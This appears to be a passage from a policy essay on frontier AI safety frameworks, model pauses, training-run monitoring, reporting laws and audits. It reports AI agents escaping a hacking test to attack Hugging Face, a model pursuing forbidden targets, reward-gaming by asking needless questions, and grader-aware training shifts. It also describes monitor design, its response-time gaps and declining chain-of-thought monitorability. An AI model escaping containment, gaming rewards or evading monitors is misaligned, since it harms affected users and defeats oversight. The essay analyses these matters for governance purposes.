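Developers should tell outsiders in their frameworks which dangers they test for, what result makes them act, what they then do and who can check. If the maker of an invoice agent promises only to "respond appropriately to unacceptable risks", nobody could show that it had broken the promise. If it instead promises to halt every run of a model within 30 minutes of an unauthorised internet connection, and to give an auditor the logs, a run that continued for two hours after such a connection would be a clear breach.

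OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two fairly specific thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

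The standard for safeguards is much vaguer. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The missing number matters because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100 times as many trials without a failure as ruling out 1 in 100.

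### What happens to a model already running?

The three best-known frameworks differ in what makes the developer act.

| Framework | What leads to action | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The company's own assessment of risk | Publishes risk reports, with provision for outside review, and a roadmap of safety work |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model reaches a "tracked" or "critical" capability level | Assesses the risk and reduces it in proportion |
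| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical | Adds safeguards before release, or during development as well |

Perez concludes that such frameworks provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model in use. OpenAI's framework fits this description, since its main duties apply during development and before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest update added the tracked levels so that the company would start assessing and reducing risks before they became critical. That helps people act earlier, but a model can cause harm without gaining new abilities, for instance when customers connect it to new tools.

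Anthropic once promised more than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, Anthropic would also withdraw a released model and replace it with a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger protection and the company could provide neither that nor an adequate temporary substitute.

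In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of what it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The company no longer promises to pause even if its rivals continue. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If Perez is right about the current text, the promise to withdraw a released model is also gone.

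The argument for the change is that one company's pause achieves little if less careful rivals carry on. This is reasonable for development, where a rival may soon build a similar model, but weaker for a model already in use. If an agent is corrupting customers' accounts, withdrawing it protects those customers whatever other companies do.

Companies can stop a running model without a written promise, and sometimes do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The gap in the frameworks is the lack of a published trigger that outsiders could use to judge a company that keeps a model running.

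A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, narrows the gap a little. It has sections on detecting serious safety incidents, responding to them and reporting them to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Regulators may find those extra practices the hardest to enforce.

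Microsoft took a different approach in September 2026, when it published a draft code for the behaviour of its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, much as Benavoli and colleagues propose scoring obedience before work. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing down an order of priorities doesn't ensure that a model learns it. The company would still have to decide when to shut a model down.

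### The Astra pause

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and a day later it announced the first restrictions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | After the Hugging Face attack, paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before it resumed |
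| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

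Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to do so at the Critical level. The company paused before it was certain, which is right when the possible harm is large and a pause is manageable. It also restarted more carefully than in July, when it left the agents unchanged. This time it strengthened the isolation of its test environments, extended its monitoring and changed how it trained the models.

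OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July attack, and added tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But if OpenAI had run 100 such tests, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with Astra going after the targets 3% of the time, and would be little evidence of how it behaves in situations it can tell apart from a test.

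Protection against misuse was less complete. When tested with requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI therefore added classifiers around the model and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The Astra pause also exposed a weakness in the framework's trigger. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, the level at which the framework required safeguards during development, but it was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that carried out the attack had therefore not been rated Critical. A framework with a threshold for what a model can do also needs one for what it does, such as getting onto the internet without permission.

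The same month, however, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards set out there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models may have been safer, or the company may have accepted more risk. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the two companies don't share a threshold. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework within days of pausing under it, so its next model may face a different test.

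### Watching models while they learn

The August changes also affected training. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new multi-stage monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, or piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

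If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. It is also more specific than anything in the capability thresholds, because it includes a signal, a deadline and an action.

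The rule still leaves time for an agent to do damage. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so an agent could run for about an hour, or take about 3,600 actions at one per second, before staff had to pause it. That is much faster than in July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, but it is too slow for an agent that can delete a database with one command. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

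*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had used up to July. A week later, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. This is a substantial change for systems that learn with little oversight, because the riskiest behaviour may appear long before anyone considers releasing the model.

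Monitoring a training run can miss what the model learns from it. OpenAI's reviewers look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Composer's habit of asking needless questions would match none of these, although it too was a way of avoiding a penalty. A model could learn to do whatever its grader scores highly through thousands of steps that are each permitted. To find such habits, developers have to compare versions of the model and check which behaviour the reward is reinforcing, as Anthropic did before it rolled back Mythos Preview's training.

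One part of the monitoring, reading the chain of thought a model writes before it answers, may also become less reliable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and their colleagues at OpenAI, reports that stronger base models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together the results led the team to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

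OpenAI extended similar monitoring to Astra's customers. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If a monitor intervenes while a firm's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI can therefore halt a single task without withdrawing the model, which partly answers Perez's objection. But the task may stop halfway, so this doesn't guarantee a safe state.

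### Laws that make developers report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who reveal serious dangers, which matters because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own rule.

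New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits, but these don't start until 2028.

| Check | What outsiders receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 15 days | The developer writes the promises that the state enforces |
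| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | A report doesn't give the state power to halt a model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit each year from 2028 | The model may change many times between audits |
| White House Accord (2026) | Audits that companies agree to | Companies can refuse without breaking a law |
| Evaluators inside companies | Access while staff make decisions | The company may control what evaluators see and publish |

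Faster reporting helps only if the law covers the right events. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had started a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. But the alert probably didn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, except in tests designed to provoke this. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test that escaped its environment fits that exception.

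Developers can fill some of this gap voluntarily. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Such reports could warn outsiders about a problem before anyone is hurt. But OpenAI chooses which cases to report, so a low number could mean that its models behaved well or that it found or disclosed little.

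### Audits and evaluators inside companies

An annual audit can't examine every version of a model that changes every five hours, since there would be about 1,750 versions a year. The auditor could instead check whether the company follows its process. To check OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, the auditor could compare the time of each highest-priority alert from the past year with the time of the pause, and ask for the evidence behind every alert that staff dismissed.

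OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. If staff had to record why they thought a run was safe, an auditor could later check whether they had ignored contrary evidence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommends audits. It is voluntary, so its main value may be that it makes refusing an audit embarrassing. A company that believes an audit would reveal something worse has little incentive to agree to one.

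In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as models become more capable. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to hosting evaluators. In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies had publicly called for an international ability to slow the development of automated AI research.

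Evaluators who work inside a company can question a decision before it causes harm. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack only afterwards, whereas a resident evaluator could have asked on 27 June why the test was still running. This would have helped only if the evaluator had seen the alert and could report it to someone able to overrule the staff. An evaluator who depends on the company for access and needs its permission to speak to a regulator has little more power than an employee.

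### Secrecy, cost and promises on paper

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A precise description of a monitor could help an attacker avoid it, and could also end up in a later model's training data. Højmark and colleagues provided evidence for the second concern when they changed what models did by training them on documents about their graders. SB 53 lets companies remove sensitive details from what they publish if they explain the omissions as far as security allows and keep the originals for five years.

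Secrecy is harder to justify for the trigger and the response than for how the monitor works. Telling the public that staff must pause a run after 30 minutes doesn't show an attacker how to avoid the alert. Developers could publish the deadline, how often staff met it and the number of alerts, and share the details of the monitor only with evaluators.

Cost is another reason why a company might promise little. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on running models in training and tests would spend about $20 million on monitoring them, while the largest fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million. The fine alone would not justify monitoring, but the damage from an incident, or from customers learning that the company had skipped the checks, might.

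Competition adds to the pressure on developers to relax their safety promises. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Such an exception can be reasonable when one more model adds little danger, but it also lets the least careful company weaken everyone else's promises. A legal minimum for all companies would reduce that pressure.

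If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers also have reason to replace "within 30 minutes" with "promptly". Lawmakers could prevent this by setting the minimum contents themselves, including a trigger for halting a model in use, a deadline and a named person with authority to act. Auditors would then need to test the rule as well as confirm that it exists. They could set off a realistic alert without warning and time how long staff take to pause the run.
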